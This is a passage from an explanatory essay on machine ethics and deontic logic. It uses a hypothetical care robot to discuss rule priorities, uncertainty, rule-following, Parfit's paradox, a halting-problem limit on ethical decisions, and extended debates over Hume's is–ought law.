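Suppose the engineer also adds P2: "If the patient might die, R1 takes priority over R2." A lucid patient whose life is at risk meets both conditions, so the robot needs a priority between P1 and P2. It could derive that from another rule, but eventually the engineer has to supply a premise about priorities that the robot doesn't derive. The robot could derive from P1 that R2 comes first only because P1 is itself about priority. R1, R2 and R3 are about harm, consent and deception, and no ranking follows from them.

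Parent's treatment of exceptions also depends on a priority principle. Nobody has to rank the asparagus rule above the rule against eating with your fingers, because the logic already assumes that the narrower of two incompatible rules prevails. This principle doesn't help with R1 and R2, since neither is a special case of the other. Lawyers have similar maxims, for example that a later law prevails over an earlier one and that a higher authority's law prevails over a lower authority's. When an old national law conflicts with a new local one, these two maxims give opposite answers.

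### When outcomes are uncertain

So far, each action has led to one known state. In practice, a missed dose might do serious harm or none at all. R1 requires the robot to prevent serious harm but doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be, so it leaves open whether the robot breaks the rule by accepting the refusal when the chance of serious harm is one in a hundred.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that this kind of information is part of what "ought" means in practical advice. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from about 1993, interprets "You ought to do A if C" as the claim that, if you know C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

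Pearl uses rough scales instead of exact numbers. An outcome has a surprise of 0 if it is a serious possibility and a higher number if it is less likely. Its value is −1 if it is very undesirable, 0 if it is bearable and +1 if it is very desirable. In his umbrella example, rain from a clear sky has a surprise of 1, and being caught in the rain without an umbrella has a value of −1. On a cloudy day, getting caught is a serious possibility, so leaving the umbrella to chance scores −1. Taking it scores 0, so you ought to take it. On a clear day, both options score 0 and the obligation disappears, although getting wet is just as unpleasant.

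Besides likelihoods and values, an agent needs causal knowledge, including knowledge of what it can control. Without it, the same calculation also supports the advice that if it is cloudy and you have no umbrella, you ought to stop the rain. In another of Pearl's examples, one robot says the room is too dark, and a second tells it to push the light switch up. The first replies that the switch is already up, so the second tells it to push the switch down. The second robot still prefers light to darkness, but it reverses its advice because it now has reason to believe that the switch works the opposite way from normal.

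Pearl concludes that logicians who tried to capture "ought" with a single operator, separate from belief and causation, had little chance of succeeding. He limits his account to advice about pursuing safety and avoiding danger, and sets aside obligations that come from moral conviction. But his argument also seems to apply to moral rules about outcomes, such as R1. It is weaker for R3, because the robot knows that hiding the drug is deceptive whatever happens afterward.

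Even a robot with accurate probabilities would need an attitude to risk. When an action has serious chances of both disaster and great success, Pearl's calculation classifies its value as ambiguous. He suggests rating such actions as badly as disasters, but calls other attitudes "perfectly legitimate". Two robots with the same rules and probabilities could therefore act differently because one is designed to be more cautious.

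### Planning with several moral theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty about outcomes together with uncertainty about which moral theory to follow. Its running example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbor Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery is two hours away.

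In the model, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death has a value of −10, taking the insulin immediately has an expected value of −5, and waiting for both hours has an expected value of −8.4. A utilitarian who used these numbers would tell Hal to take the insulin. Under a theory with an absolute duty not to steal, he should wait, because taking the insulin breaks that duty in every outcome.

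Kolker and colleagues let a planning problem contain both theories. They leave the choice of theories to stakeholders, such as owners, regulators and the people the system affects. Stakeholders can also rank the theories, and can give two the same rank if they are unsure which should prevail.

The planner compares risky actions using a procedure that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls *hypothetical retrospection*. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the original decision was acceptable, given what people could have known at the time. Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has no reason to regret its decision, since it knowingly accepted the risk. If it makes the beauty product, it can regret missing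 the chance to save lives.

The program turns this into a comparison between outcomes. Suppose action 1 could lead to one outcome and action 2 to another. The first outcome counts against the second if it meets two conditions:

- The second outcome violates a moral theory that the first does not.
- Action 2 had a higher probability of violating that theory than action 1.

Ideally, the program finds an action that cannot lead to an outcome open to this criticism. Otherwise, it chooses the action least likely to lead to one.

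Kolker and colleagues object to relying on expected utility alone. If an injury has a value of −10 and a death has a value of −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which they think few people would accept. Hansson's procedure gives the program another way to handle risk, but adopting it is also a normative choice, as is ranking theories. Kolker and colleagues mention an alternative to ranking from Ecoffet and Lehman, who assign each theory a credence and have the theories vote on what to do. A theory with low credence can still affect the result, whereas in a strict ranking a low-ranked theory might matter only when higher-ranked theories rate the options equally.

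### What counts as harm or consent

The robot also has to apply the words in its rules. Suppose the patient agreed on Monday to "whatever the doctors think best" and refused her dose on Tuesday. Whether R2 requires the robot to act on the agreement or the refusal depends on what counts as agreement, which R2 does not define.

Some mistakes in applying rules come from poor perception. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, points out that even a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner would have to translate what it perceives into morally relevant terms. His example is a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down towers of soda cans that belong to someone other than its operator. It refuses an order to knock down such a tower, but it obeys an order to drive straight ahead and hits the tower because it doesn't connect driving forward with knocking the tower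 down. Better sensors and more knowledge of physics would help with that, but they wouldn't settle whether the care robot should count a nod from a heavily sedated patient as consent.

An engineer could add a definition or a list of examples, but these also need interpretation. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, draw on an argument by Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher shows a child how to "add 2" by writing 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks her to continue in the same way. She correctly writes 12, 14, 16, 18, 20. When the teacher asks her to start from 1000, she writes 1000, 1004, 1008. She insists that she is doing the same as before, because her rule was to add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that.

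Her earlier answers fit both her rule and the teacher's. They also fit infinitely many others, so no finite list of examples can single out the rule the teacher meant. According to Seo and Thorson, writing the rule as a computer program doesn't fully solve the problem. People need further rules to interpret the code, and a physical computer can malfunction, so we can't define the correct answer as whatever the computer prints.

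The same thing can happen with consent. Suppose an engineer gives the robot a hundred past cases in which patients consented, and in all of them the patient said yes and was lucid. The cases fit both the rule "consent is saying yes" and the rule "consent is saying yes while lucid". The two rules differ when a patient delirious with fever says yes, and the hundred cases can't show which rule the hospital meant.

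Wittgenstein's answer, as Seo and Thorson present it, is that following a rule correctly depends on the shared practice of a community. If each person's private understanding were the only standard, nobody could be mistaken about whether they were following a rule. Basketball players learn what a free throw is by playing with others who correct them, as well as by reading the rulebook. Seo and Thorson argue that ethical rules may have no widely agreed community that can judge whether somebody is applying them correctly. A community's understanding of a rule can also change after engineers have written the rule into a machine.

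Rules are still useful, since people can add 2 without difficulty, and doctors, courts and patients agree about many cases of consent. The difficulty is greatest where their practices differ, as they may over a refusal from a patient with early dementia. The engineer then has to choose whose practice to follow, and that choice can determine whether calling the nurse breaks R2.

### Choosing the logic

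Two engineers can agree on the rules, their priorities and the meaning of every word, and still derive different conclusions because they use different logics. In the care robot example, when neither A nor B ranks above the other, the robot may choose either under one definition of the "best" states, but everything is obligatory under another.

Parent and Benzmüller's work on the repugnant conclusion provides a more substantial case. They formalize a shorter argument by Parfit, the mere addition paradox, which leads to the repugnant conclusion if one repeats it enough times. It compares three populations:

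- X is a population in which everybody has a very good life.
- X+ contains the same people with the same lives, plus some extra people whose lives are less good but still worth living.
- Y is the same size as X+, and everybody in it is equally well off. The average quality of life is slightly higher than in X+ but lower than in X.

Parfit's argument rests on three judgments that each seem plausible. X+ is at least as good as X, since adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse. Y is better than X+, since it has a higher average and more equality. X is better than Y, because anyone who denied this would have to accept the same reasoning at each later step and end up preferring a huge population with lives barely worth living.

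Parent and Benzmüller translate these judgments into deontic logic. "X is at least as good as Y" becomes "X is permitted, given a choice between X and Y". "X is better than Y" adds that Y is forbidden given that choice. They use software to check whether all three judgments can be true together. The answer depends on the conditions the logic places on the ranking of states and on how it defines conditional obligation.

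| Condition on the ranking of states | Best means optimal | Best means maximal | Lewis's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least as good as" is transitive | Contradiction | Contradiction if there are finitely many states | Contradiction |
| Only "strictly better than" has to be transitive | Consistent | Contradiction if there are finitely many states | Consistent |
| No circles of strictly better states | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

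On the optimal reading, a best state is at least as good as every alternative. If the ranking is transitive, the first two judgments entail that Y is at least as good as X, which contradicts the third. If the logic only excludes circles, the first two judgments don't entail this, and a person can hold all three without contradiction.

Weakening transitivity does not always help. Parent and Benzmüller also test a condition called an interval order, which allows for differences too small to notice. For instance, x and y might count as equally good, and so might y and z, but not x and z. This condition leads to a contradiction under all three definitions.

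The maximal reading, on which a best state is one that no alternative beats, offers another way to avoid the contradiction. On this reading, the three judgments are consistent with a fully transitive ranking if there is an endless sequence of better and better states. The software confirmed the contradiction for models with up to seven states, and Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand. They consider it questionable to allow endless sequences, because a conflict between two obligations can then make everything obligatory.

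An engineer can reject some logics on technical grounds like these, but ethicists dispute whether "better than" is transitive. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued for giving up transitivity to avoid Parfit's conclusion. A designer may take a side without noticing by ranking states by the sets of rules they break. That ranking is transitive, because if one set is contained in a second and the second in a third, the first is contained in the third. With a finite number of rules, it also can't produce an endless sequence of improvements. So no finite list of rules, used this way, could support all three of Parfit's judgments.

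### A right answer that no program can always find

A rule set can also determine which option is right without giving a machine any reliable way to find it. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) construct such a case from the trolley problem.

An engineer in custody once tried to send a trolley into a group of workers. She now claims to have reformed and wants to install an automatic controller she has built for a railway switch. She hands over its complete source code, and a robot has to decide whether to release her. The robot ought to release her and let her install the controller if it would never send a train onto a track closed for work, and ought to keep her in custody if some input would make it do so. Exactly one option is right, the robot has all the relevant information, and nothing depends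 on chance.

No program can make this decision correctly for every possible controller. The proof uses the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to the result that no program can solve this problem in every case.

To see why, suppose there were such a program, called H. A programmer could use H to build a second program, T, which takes the code of any program as input. T uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. T then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. Now suppose T receives its own code. If T stops, H must have output yes, so T runs forever. If T runs forever, H must have output no, so T stops. Either way there is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

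Englert and colleagues then connect this result to the railway. Take any program B and any input y, and build a controller as follows:

1. The controller receives a signal that is n characters long.
2. It simulates the first n steps of B running on y.
3. If B stops within those n steps, the controller sends the train toward the workers. Otherwise it does nothing harmful.

This controller always finishes quickly, but it is dangerous for at least one signal if and only if B halts on y. A robot that could always tell whether a controller is dangerous could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

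The robot could test one signal after another, and if the controller is dangerous, the robot will eventually find a signal that proves it. But if the controller is safe, the search never ends, and the robot keeps an innocent engineer in custody forever. Adding ethical rules or clarifying their order of priority would not help, because the rule about releasing her is already clear.

One remedy is to change what the robot has to decide. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof is routine, even though no program can always find one. But a robot that released engineers only when they supplied a proof would follow a different rule, and it would detain someone who had written safe software but couldn't prove it.

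The result refutes the claim that a machine could identify the right option whenever there is one. It leaves open how often machines would fail in practice. A program can correctly assess many controllers, including all those without loops. Englert and colleagues say that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, and that even defining a "typical" case is difficult. They make no claim about whether a human guard could do better. A real controller has limited memory, so an exhaustive check would end in principle, though it might take too long to be practical.

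The care robot does not face this problem when it chooses among A, B and C, because it can quickly check three states against three rules. It might face the problem if it had a rule such as "Never install software that could harm a patient", which covers everything another program might ever do.

Englert and colleagues worry that a government could misuse their result to excuse an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon as a provably unavoidable error. The theorem doesn't support that excuse, because it shows that every program fails in some cases, but a different program might have handled that particular case correctly.

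## Why facts and logic alone do not yield a first rule

So far, people have supplied every normative premise the care robot uses: its three rules, the ranking of harm against consent, and the account of what counts as consent. The next question is whether a robot with a detailed enough description of the world could work out what it ought to do from the facts alone. Philosophers usually approach this question through a paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

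### Hume's law

Hume writes that the moral systems he has read all begin with ordinary claims about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not". Then, to his surprise, every sentence has an "ought" or an "ought not" in it. Readers barely notice the change, but Hume thinks it matters a great deal. He argues that "ought" claims express "some new relation or affirmation", and that an author should explain how that relation can follow from claims of an entirely different kind.

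Hume adds that such a deduction "seems altogether inconceivable", and scholars still disagree about whether he thought it was impossible. *Hume's law* is the stronger thesis that purely descriptive premises do not entail normative conclusions. For example, "The patient in bed 4 is in pain" is descriptive, and "The robot ought to bring her the drug" is normative. Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, lists Karl Popper and R. M. Hare among the law's defenders, and Philippa Foot and John Searle among those who reject it in some form. The logician Arthur Prior appears on both lists, for works published in 1949 and 1960.

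If the law holds, the argument "The patient is in pain, so the robot ought to bring her the drug" is not valid. It becomes valid if we add "If a patient is in pain, the robot ought to bring her the drug." This is a *bridge premise*, which links a descriptive claim to a normative one. In ordinary conversation, people leave out bridge premises that everybody accepts, so the facts can seem to establish the conclusion on their own.

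### Prior's dilemma

Prior's 1960 argument against Hume's law needs only elementary logic. Pigden (2025) reduces it to two short arguments in a review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*.

Tea-Drinker 1:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Tea-Drinker 2:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
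3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. An "either … or" statement is true if at least one half is true, and if the statement is true but one half is false, the other half must be true.

If the either-or statement is normative, then in Tea-Drinker 1 a normative conclusion follows from a descriptive premise. If it is descriptive, then in Tea-Drinker 2 a plainly normative conclusion follows from only descriptive premises. So if every statement is either descriptive or normative, the simple version of Hume's law is false.

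Some logicians reject the kind of step that Tea-Drinker 2 takes. Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility*, another review of Russell's book, gives a variant of Prior's argument that avoids this step. It assumes that the negation of a descriptive statement is also descriptive:

1. Tea-Drinker 1 is valid, so Hume's law requires the either-or statement to be descriptive.
2. Its negation is then descriptive as well.
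3. That negation entails that it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, so this must also be descriptive.
4. Negating it again gives a descriptive statement that entails "All New Zealanders ought to be shot."

Hume's law therefore fails on this route too.

### Conclusions with replaceable parts

Tea-Drinker 1 still seems like a cheat, because its premise has nothing to do with New Zealanders. In 1989 Pigden proposed a repair based on the old idea that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that isn't already in the premises. If a word appears only in the conclusion, we can replace it with any other word of the same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. For example, the premise about tea also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. The validity of Tea-Drinker 1 therefore doesn't depend on the moral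 content of its conclusion. The validity of Tea-Drinker 2 does, because that argument becomes invalid if we make the hedgehog substitution in the second premise but not in the conclusion.

Pigden's version of the law says that moral words can appear in the conclusion of a valid argument without appearing in the premises only if other words of the same grammatical type could replace them without making the argument invalid. He holds that the same is true of other nonlogical words, such as "hedgehog". Logical words are an exception, since "p" entails "not not p" even though "not" is absent from the premise. Deontic logic treats "ought" as a logical word, so Pigden has to deny that deontic logic is really logic. Russell finds this too restrictive, and it would also mean that many of the systems that derive obligations for machines don't count as logic.

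Gerhard Schurz's 1997 repair allows "ought" to be a logical word. He proves for a broad class of logics that if "ought" appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace whatever is in its scope and the argument will still be valid. The premise about tea also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be, in Pigden's words, "praised pampered and preserved". The conclusion gives no guidance, because the opposite instruction would follow just as well.

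Schurz has to start with a list of the words that count as normative. Russell objects that defenders and critics of Hume's law often disagree about which words belong on that list. Pigden adds that Schurz's result doesn't cover logics with bridging principles, such as the principle that whatever ought to happen can happen.

### Switching the ideal worlds

Prior's trick also works outside ethics. In *Barriers to Consequence*, Restall and Russell (2010) point out that similar counterexamples threaten the principle that claims about particular things do not entail a claim about everything. Few people would give up that principle because of such a trick, so Restall and Russell looked for a way to state all such principles so that the trick would not refute them.

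They asked what kind of change could make a conclusion false while leaving the premises true. Pigden illustrates this with the Cambridge spies. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" stays true however many other spies we add. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true if Burgess and Maclean are the only ones, but it becomes false when we add Anthony Blunt, who stayed in Britain. For "ought", we change the standard of what is ideal instead.

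Russell makes this precise with models. Each model contains some possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and one of them is the actual world. The model also specifies which factual sentences are true in each world. Finally, it marks at least one world as ideal, meaning that everything in it is as it ought to be. The truth conditions are as follows:

- O(p) is true if p is true in every ideal world.
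- P(p) is true if p is true in at least one ideal world.

A *switch* changes which worlds are ideal and leaves everything else in the model unchanged. A sentence is normative if, in some model where it is true, a switch would make it false. Otherwise it is descriptive. The same definitions apply to a set of premises, which is true when all its members are true.

These definitions don't depend on whether a sentence contains the word "ought". "The robot ought either to deliver the drug or not to deliver it" is true whichever worlds are ideal, so it counts as descriptive.

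Russell then proves this theorem:

A descriptive set of premises Γ does not entail a normative conclusion φ, unless every switch of every model of Γ leaves φ true.

(A model of Γ is a model in which all the premises in Γ are true.) The proof is short:

1. Suppose the exception does not apply. Then Γ is true in some model M, and a switch turns M into a model N in which φ is false.
2. Since Γ is descriptive, the switch cannot make it false. So Γ is true in N.
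3. N is therefore a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so Γ does not entail φ.

An example needs only two worlds. A hospital robot delivers a drug now in world 1 and delays it to save money in world 2. The patient is in pain in both, and world 2 is the actual one.

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal world | World 1 | World 2 |
| The patient is in pain | True | True |
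| The robot delays the drug | True | True |
| The robot could deliver the drug now | True | True |
| The robot ought to deliver the drug now | True | False |

All the facts are the same in M and N, including facts about what the robot could have done. Only the obligation differs, so the facts do not entail it.

Prior's arguments no longer refute the law when we state it this way. The conclusion of Tea-Drinker 1 is normative, because a switch can make it false in some models where tea-drinking is uncommon. But whenever the premise of Tea-Drinker 1 is true, the half about tea keeps the conclusion true after any switch, so the argument falls under the exception. The premises of Tea-Drinker 2 are normative as a set. Both are true in a model where tea-drinking is uncommon and all New Zealanders are shot in every ideal world, but a switch to a world where New Zealanders are alive makes the either-or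 premise false.

Restall and Russell's earlier, stricter definition counted a sentence as normative only if, in every model where it was true, a switch could make it false. Under that definition, the either-or statement was neither normative nor descriptive. Peter Vranas objected that the statement amounts to "If tea-drinking is not common in England, all New Zealanders ought to be shot", which is the sort of normative premise someone would need to get from a claim about tea to a conclusion about shooting. Russell's later definition counts the statement as normative, which is also why her theorem needs an exception.

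### A knowledge base without rules

The robots proposed by Bringsjord and colleagues act only when they can prove an action permissible. Suppose an engineer deletes the ethical code from their premises. The remaining premises are descriptive, and they leave it possible for a robot either to deliver a drug now or to wait.

In a model where these premises are true and there are worlds of both kinds, the robot might wait in every ideal world. Delivering the drug now is then neither obligatory nor permitted. If it instead delivers the drug now in every ideal world, waiting is neither obligatory nor permitted. The premises are true in both cases, so they don't entail that either action is obligatory or permitted. The robot could not use them to prove that any action it had a choice about was permitted.

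Adding more facts would not help. The engineer could include the patient's heart rate, research on the effects of untreated pain, and a survey in which every nurse says that the robot ought to deliver the drug. The survey result contains the word "ought", but it only reports what the nurses say, so it stays true whichever worlds count as ideal. "The hospital's rules require prompt delivery" is also descriptive, because it only reports what the rules are.

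Blackson's public-safety machine, by contrast, keeps any plan that no prohibition excludes. An engineer who concludes that such a plan is permissible also assumes that whatever no rule forbids is permitted, which is a normative premise.

It can be hard to tell whether an entry in a knowledge base is descriptive. Humberstone discusses an example that the philosopher Toomas Karmo published in 1988. "Everything Alfie says is true" and "Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere" together entail that everyone ought to be sincere, though neither premise looks normative. Karmo replies that if Alfie does say that everyone ought to be sincere, then whether everything he says is true depends on which ethical standard is correct. An engineer who adds the entry "Everything in the hospital manual is correct" may think of it as a fact about a book, but if the manual contains ethical rules, the entry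 implies that they are all correct.

### Facts that cancel duties

In 1964 George Mavrodes raised a problem for Hume's law that doesn't depend on either-or statements. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, "The robot ought to call a nurse" entails "The robot can call a nurse," so "The robot cannot call a nurse" entails "It is not the case that the robot ought to call a nurse." The premise is descriptive, but the conclusion seems normative because it denies a duty.

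One reply is that denying a duty isn't a normative claim. Russell rejects this because the same reasoning supports related principles that contain no negation, such as the principle that whatever is unavoidable is permitted. Her models even make unavoidable things obligatory. If the patient will miss her eight o'clock dose whatever anybody does, she misses it in every possible world, and so in every ideal world. This obligation sounds strange, but it cannot guide anybody's choice, since nobody can change the outcome.

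Russell accepts that Mavrodes's argument is valid and that its conclusion is normative, but the argument falls under her exception. If the robot doesn't call a nurse in any possible world, it doesn't call one in any ideal world either, and a switch can't change that.

Russell needs the exception for other barriers too, not just to deal with Mavrodes. She adapts a story by David Lewis about two gods, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest. Each knows every truth that can be stated without words such as "I" and "here". Neither can deduce "I am the angry god" from this knowledge, because the sentence is true for one of them and false for the other. But if all gods live on mountains, each can deduce "If I am a god, I live on a mountain," because that is true whoever says it. Similarly, Mavrodes's conclusion follows because it is true whichever possible worlds are ideal.

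These models require ideal worlds to be possible, which builds in the principle that "ought" implies "can". Someone who thinks a debtor still ought to repay money after gambling it away would reject that requirement. Other logics have comparable principles. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), if an agent ought to bring something about in light of its beliefs, it must be possible for the agent to know that the thing is so.

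Facts can therefore remove some duties. If no nurse is on shift, a robot can derive that it has no duty to call one, but it can't derive from that fact which of its remaining options it ought to take.

### Rules about cases that do not arise

In elementary logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. So "The patient does not have a fever" entails "If the patient has a fever, the robot ought to give her aspirin." It also entails "If the patient has a fever, the robot ought to lock her in a cupboard." Both conclusions fall under the exception, because the patient's lack of fever makes them true whichever worlds are ideal.

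A robot couldn't use either rule. To derive a duty from the rule about the cupboard, it would need the premise that the patient has a fever, which contradicts the premise from which it derived the rule. If she develops a fever, the robot has to withdraw both the original premise and the rule.

Tea-Drinker 1 and Tea-Drinker 2 also cannot both be sound, because the first requires that tea-drinking be common in England and the second requires that it not be. So nobody could use the first to establish the either-or statement and then use that statement in the second to establish that New Zealanders ought to be shot. Humberstone traces this observation to J. M. Shorter.

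The conditional obligations that Parent and Benzmüller formalize work differently. An obligation to give a patient aspirin if she has a fever depends on the best states in which she has one, whether or not she actually does, so it does not follow from her lack of fever. Humberstone notes that Russell's book does not cover conditional obligations of this kind.

### Searle's promise

John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from facts about promising. His derivation, also from 1964, has five steps:

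1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Searle allows for extra factual premises between the steps, for example that Jones was speaking seriously and that Smith has not released him. He argues that none of these premises is a moral principle. In his view, to promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so step 3 follows from the meaning of "promise".

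A defender of Hume's law can ask whether step 2 is descriptive. If it means only that Jones spoke certain words in a society where people treat those words as binding, we can keep those facts fixed and count a world in which Jones doesn't pay as ideal. Step 5 is then false, so the argument needs a bridge premise such as "People ought to keep their promises." If step 2 already includes a real obligation, it is normative, and the argument needs the bridge premise earlier, between steps 1 and 2.

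Searle answers that promising is an institution, like money or marriage, whose rules partly define what a promise is. Nobody could describe what Jones did as a promise while leaving out the obligation. But we can describe the obligations that an institution recognizes without endorsing them. Under a dueling code, for example, a gentleman who was challenged was obligated to fight. A historian can state this as a fact and still think that the gentleman ought not to have fought.

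On this reply, steps 3 and 4 are true if they mean that Jones has an obligation according to the practice of promising. To conclude that he ought to pay, we also have to accept the practice. Most people accept it, which may be why the derivation seems to need nothing more.

### Defining moral words

Another approach is to define moral words in terms of things we can observe or measure. Suppose "The robot ought to do x" means "Of the available actions, x produces the most pleasure." A robot able to measure pleasure could then derive its duties.

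If an engineer writes this definition as a premise, it is a bridge premise. If the engineer builds it into the logic instead, the logic allows only models in which the most pleasant worlds are the ideal ones. The facts about pleasure then determine which worlds are ideal, so there are no switches to make. Every sentence about what the robot ought to do counts as descriptive, and the theorem places no limit on deriving it. Russell anticipates this kind of problem when she writes that the main danger in changing the logic is that its classification of sentences may become implausible or useless. The engineer has still chosen a utilitarian rule, but an inspector has to look for it in the logic instead of the rule set.

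Critics of such definitions often use an argument from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Someone can know that an action produces the most pleasure and still sensibly ask whether it is good, which suggests that "good" does not mean "produces the most pleasure". A naturalist can reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. But chemists needed evidence to show this, because it does not follow from the meaning of "water". A similar claim about goodness would also need support beyond logic and definitions.

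Foot's rudeness example is harder for defenders of the law. Humberstone discusses her argument that an action was rude because it caused offence by indicating a lack of respect. The premise seems factual, but calling an action rude usually criticizes it. Defenders can reply that the conclusion is descriptive if "rude" means only that the action caused such offence. If "rude" also means that there is something wrong with the action, the argument needs the premise that causing such offence is wrong.

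Foot thinks it would be perverse to accept the facts and withhold the criticism. She also doubts that just anything can count as a moral standard. Her example is an eccentric who calls a man good because he clasps and unclasps his hands. Russell's models allow a standard like that, since any non-empty set of possible worlds can be ideal. If Foot is right, some of the standards these models allow are not intelligible moral views, and a theory that excluded them might allow more conclusions to follow from facts. The theory would first have to specify which standards count as moral, and a utilitarian and a Kantian might disagree about that.

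### Is the exception too wide?

Humberstone admires Russell's book but argues that her theorem concedes Prior's main point. Prior wanted to show that we cannot divide sentences into descriptive and normative ones in a way that ensures consistent descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. Russell's theorem doesn't provide such a division, because it adds an exception and classifies premises collectively instead of one at a time.

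The either-or statement shows how the collective classification works. It is normative on its own. It forms a descriptive set with "Tea-drinking is common in England", because both are true exactly when tea-drinking is common there, but it forms a normative set with "Tea-drinking is not common in England". Humberstone objects that classifying premises collectively obscures what each one contributes.

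The objection matters less for a machine's knowledge base, because if no switch can make any single entry false, none can make the set as a whole false. So the theorem still covers every set in which each entry is descriptive.

Humberstone also notices that the proof never uses the assumption that the conclusion is normative. Dropping it gives a stronger theorem: whatever follows from descriptive premises remains true when we switch the ideal worlds in any model of those premises. Russell acknowledges in her book that the stronger version is true, but keeps the longer wording to draw attention to the cases where a switch could matter. She compares this to advice about trains in Melbourne. Every train from the suburb of Burnley goes to the city center, so visitors need advice about which train to take only for the journey back. Humberstone would state the stronger result first and then apply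 it to normative conclusions.

His most serious worry, raised tentatively, is that the exception may be a "gaping hole". He considers the principle that universal claims do not entail existence claims. This is clearly false, since "Everything is F" entails "Something is F" in standard logic. But we can state the principle in Russell's form by taking the relevant change to be the removal of objects. Removing objects cannot make "Everything is F" false, but removing every F makes "Something is F" false if other objects remain. The general version of Russell's theorem then gives a barrier between universal and existence claims, with an exception that covers the obvious counterexample. If the method can produce a limited version of such a bad principle, producing a limited version of Hume's law may do little to vindicate that law.

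A related worry is that the exception just means "unless the premises do entail the conclusion". Russell answers that it requires more, since the conclusion has to stay true after every switch. But descriptive premises also stay true after every switch, and so does anything they entail. For descriptive premises, then, the exception applies in exactly the cases where the conclusion follows.

The theorem is still useful because it shows what kind of normative conclusion can follow from facts. Such a conclusion must hold whichever possible worlds are ideal. When a robot can either deliver a drug or wait, the simple statements that it ought to deliver the drug and that it may wait both fail this test. The exception covers duties that nobody could fulfill, either-or statements with a true factual half, and other conclusions that don't favor one open option over another.

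Karmo's version of the law avoids the exception. He calls a sentence ethical in a particular world if changing the ethical standard would change whether it is true there. He claims that no sound argument leads from premises that are non-ethical in the actual world to a conclusion that is ethical in it. A sound argument's premises are true in the actual world, and if they are also non-ethical there, they remain true under every standard. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion is then true under every standard too, so it is also non-ethical.

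The drawback is that a sentence's classification then depends on the facts. The either-or statement is non-ethical if tea-drinking is common in England and may be ethical if it is not. Humberstone reports Russell's view that whether a sentence is normative should depend on its meaning and not vary from world to world. Russell's classification has the advantage that an engineer can apply it before finding out which entries are true.

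### Moral facts and bridge premises

Some philosophers take Hume's law to show that moral claims do not state facts, or that they are neither true nor false. Pigden argues that Russell's theorem supports neither view. Descriptive premises do not entail substantive normative claims for essentially the same reason that claims about particular things do not entail substantive claims about everything, and claims about the past do not entail substantive claims about the future. Nobody concludes from this that a universal claim such as "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is neither true nor false. So a moral realist can accept Hume's law and still believe there are moral facts.

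Moral facts may also depend on natural ones. Many philosophers hold that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, a view called *supervenience*. If the robot ought to relieve this patient's pain, it ought to do the same for another patient in exactly the same circumstances. A critic might conclude that a full description of the natural facts must entail the moral facts.

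Pigden replies that this confuses two kinds of necessity. Even if it is necessarily true that an action is wrong if it causes pointless agony, that conditional is not a truth of logic. An argument from "This action causes pointless agony" to "This action is wrong" would therefore still need the conditional as a premise. Supervenience would mean that some correct bridge premises exist, but a robot could not logically derive them from its factual knowledge.

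Anyone can make such an argument valid by adding the bridge premise, but the dispute then moves to that premise. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes this happening in debates between AI agents. One agent defended a normative claim with the premise that practices are justified if they align with an essential structure of lived experience. The adjudicator upheld an objection based on Hume's law because the agent had not adequately defended this premise. Across the debates, participants raised this is–ought objection against every agent's normative claims, and the adjudicator nearly always accepted it.

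The adjudicator also wrote that an explicit normative premise restores validity only if somebody has adequately justified it. That is a mistake, since the agent's argument could be valid even if the premise were absurd. But the adjudicator was right to ask why anyone should accept the premise. If the agent answers by deriving it from another normative premise, it will face the same question about that one.

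## Why deriving a rule from other rules does not justify it

People often defend one rule by deriving it from another. Suppose a nurse asks why the hospital's robot never delays pain medication to save money, and an engineer shows her this derivation:

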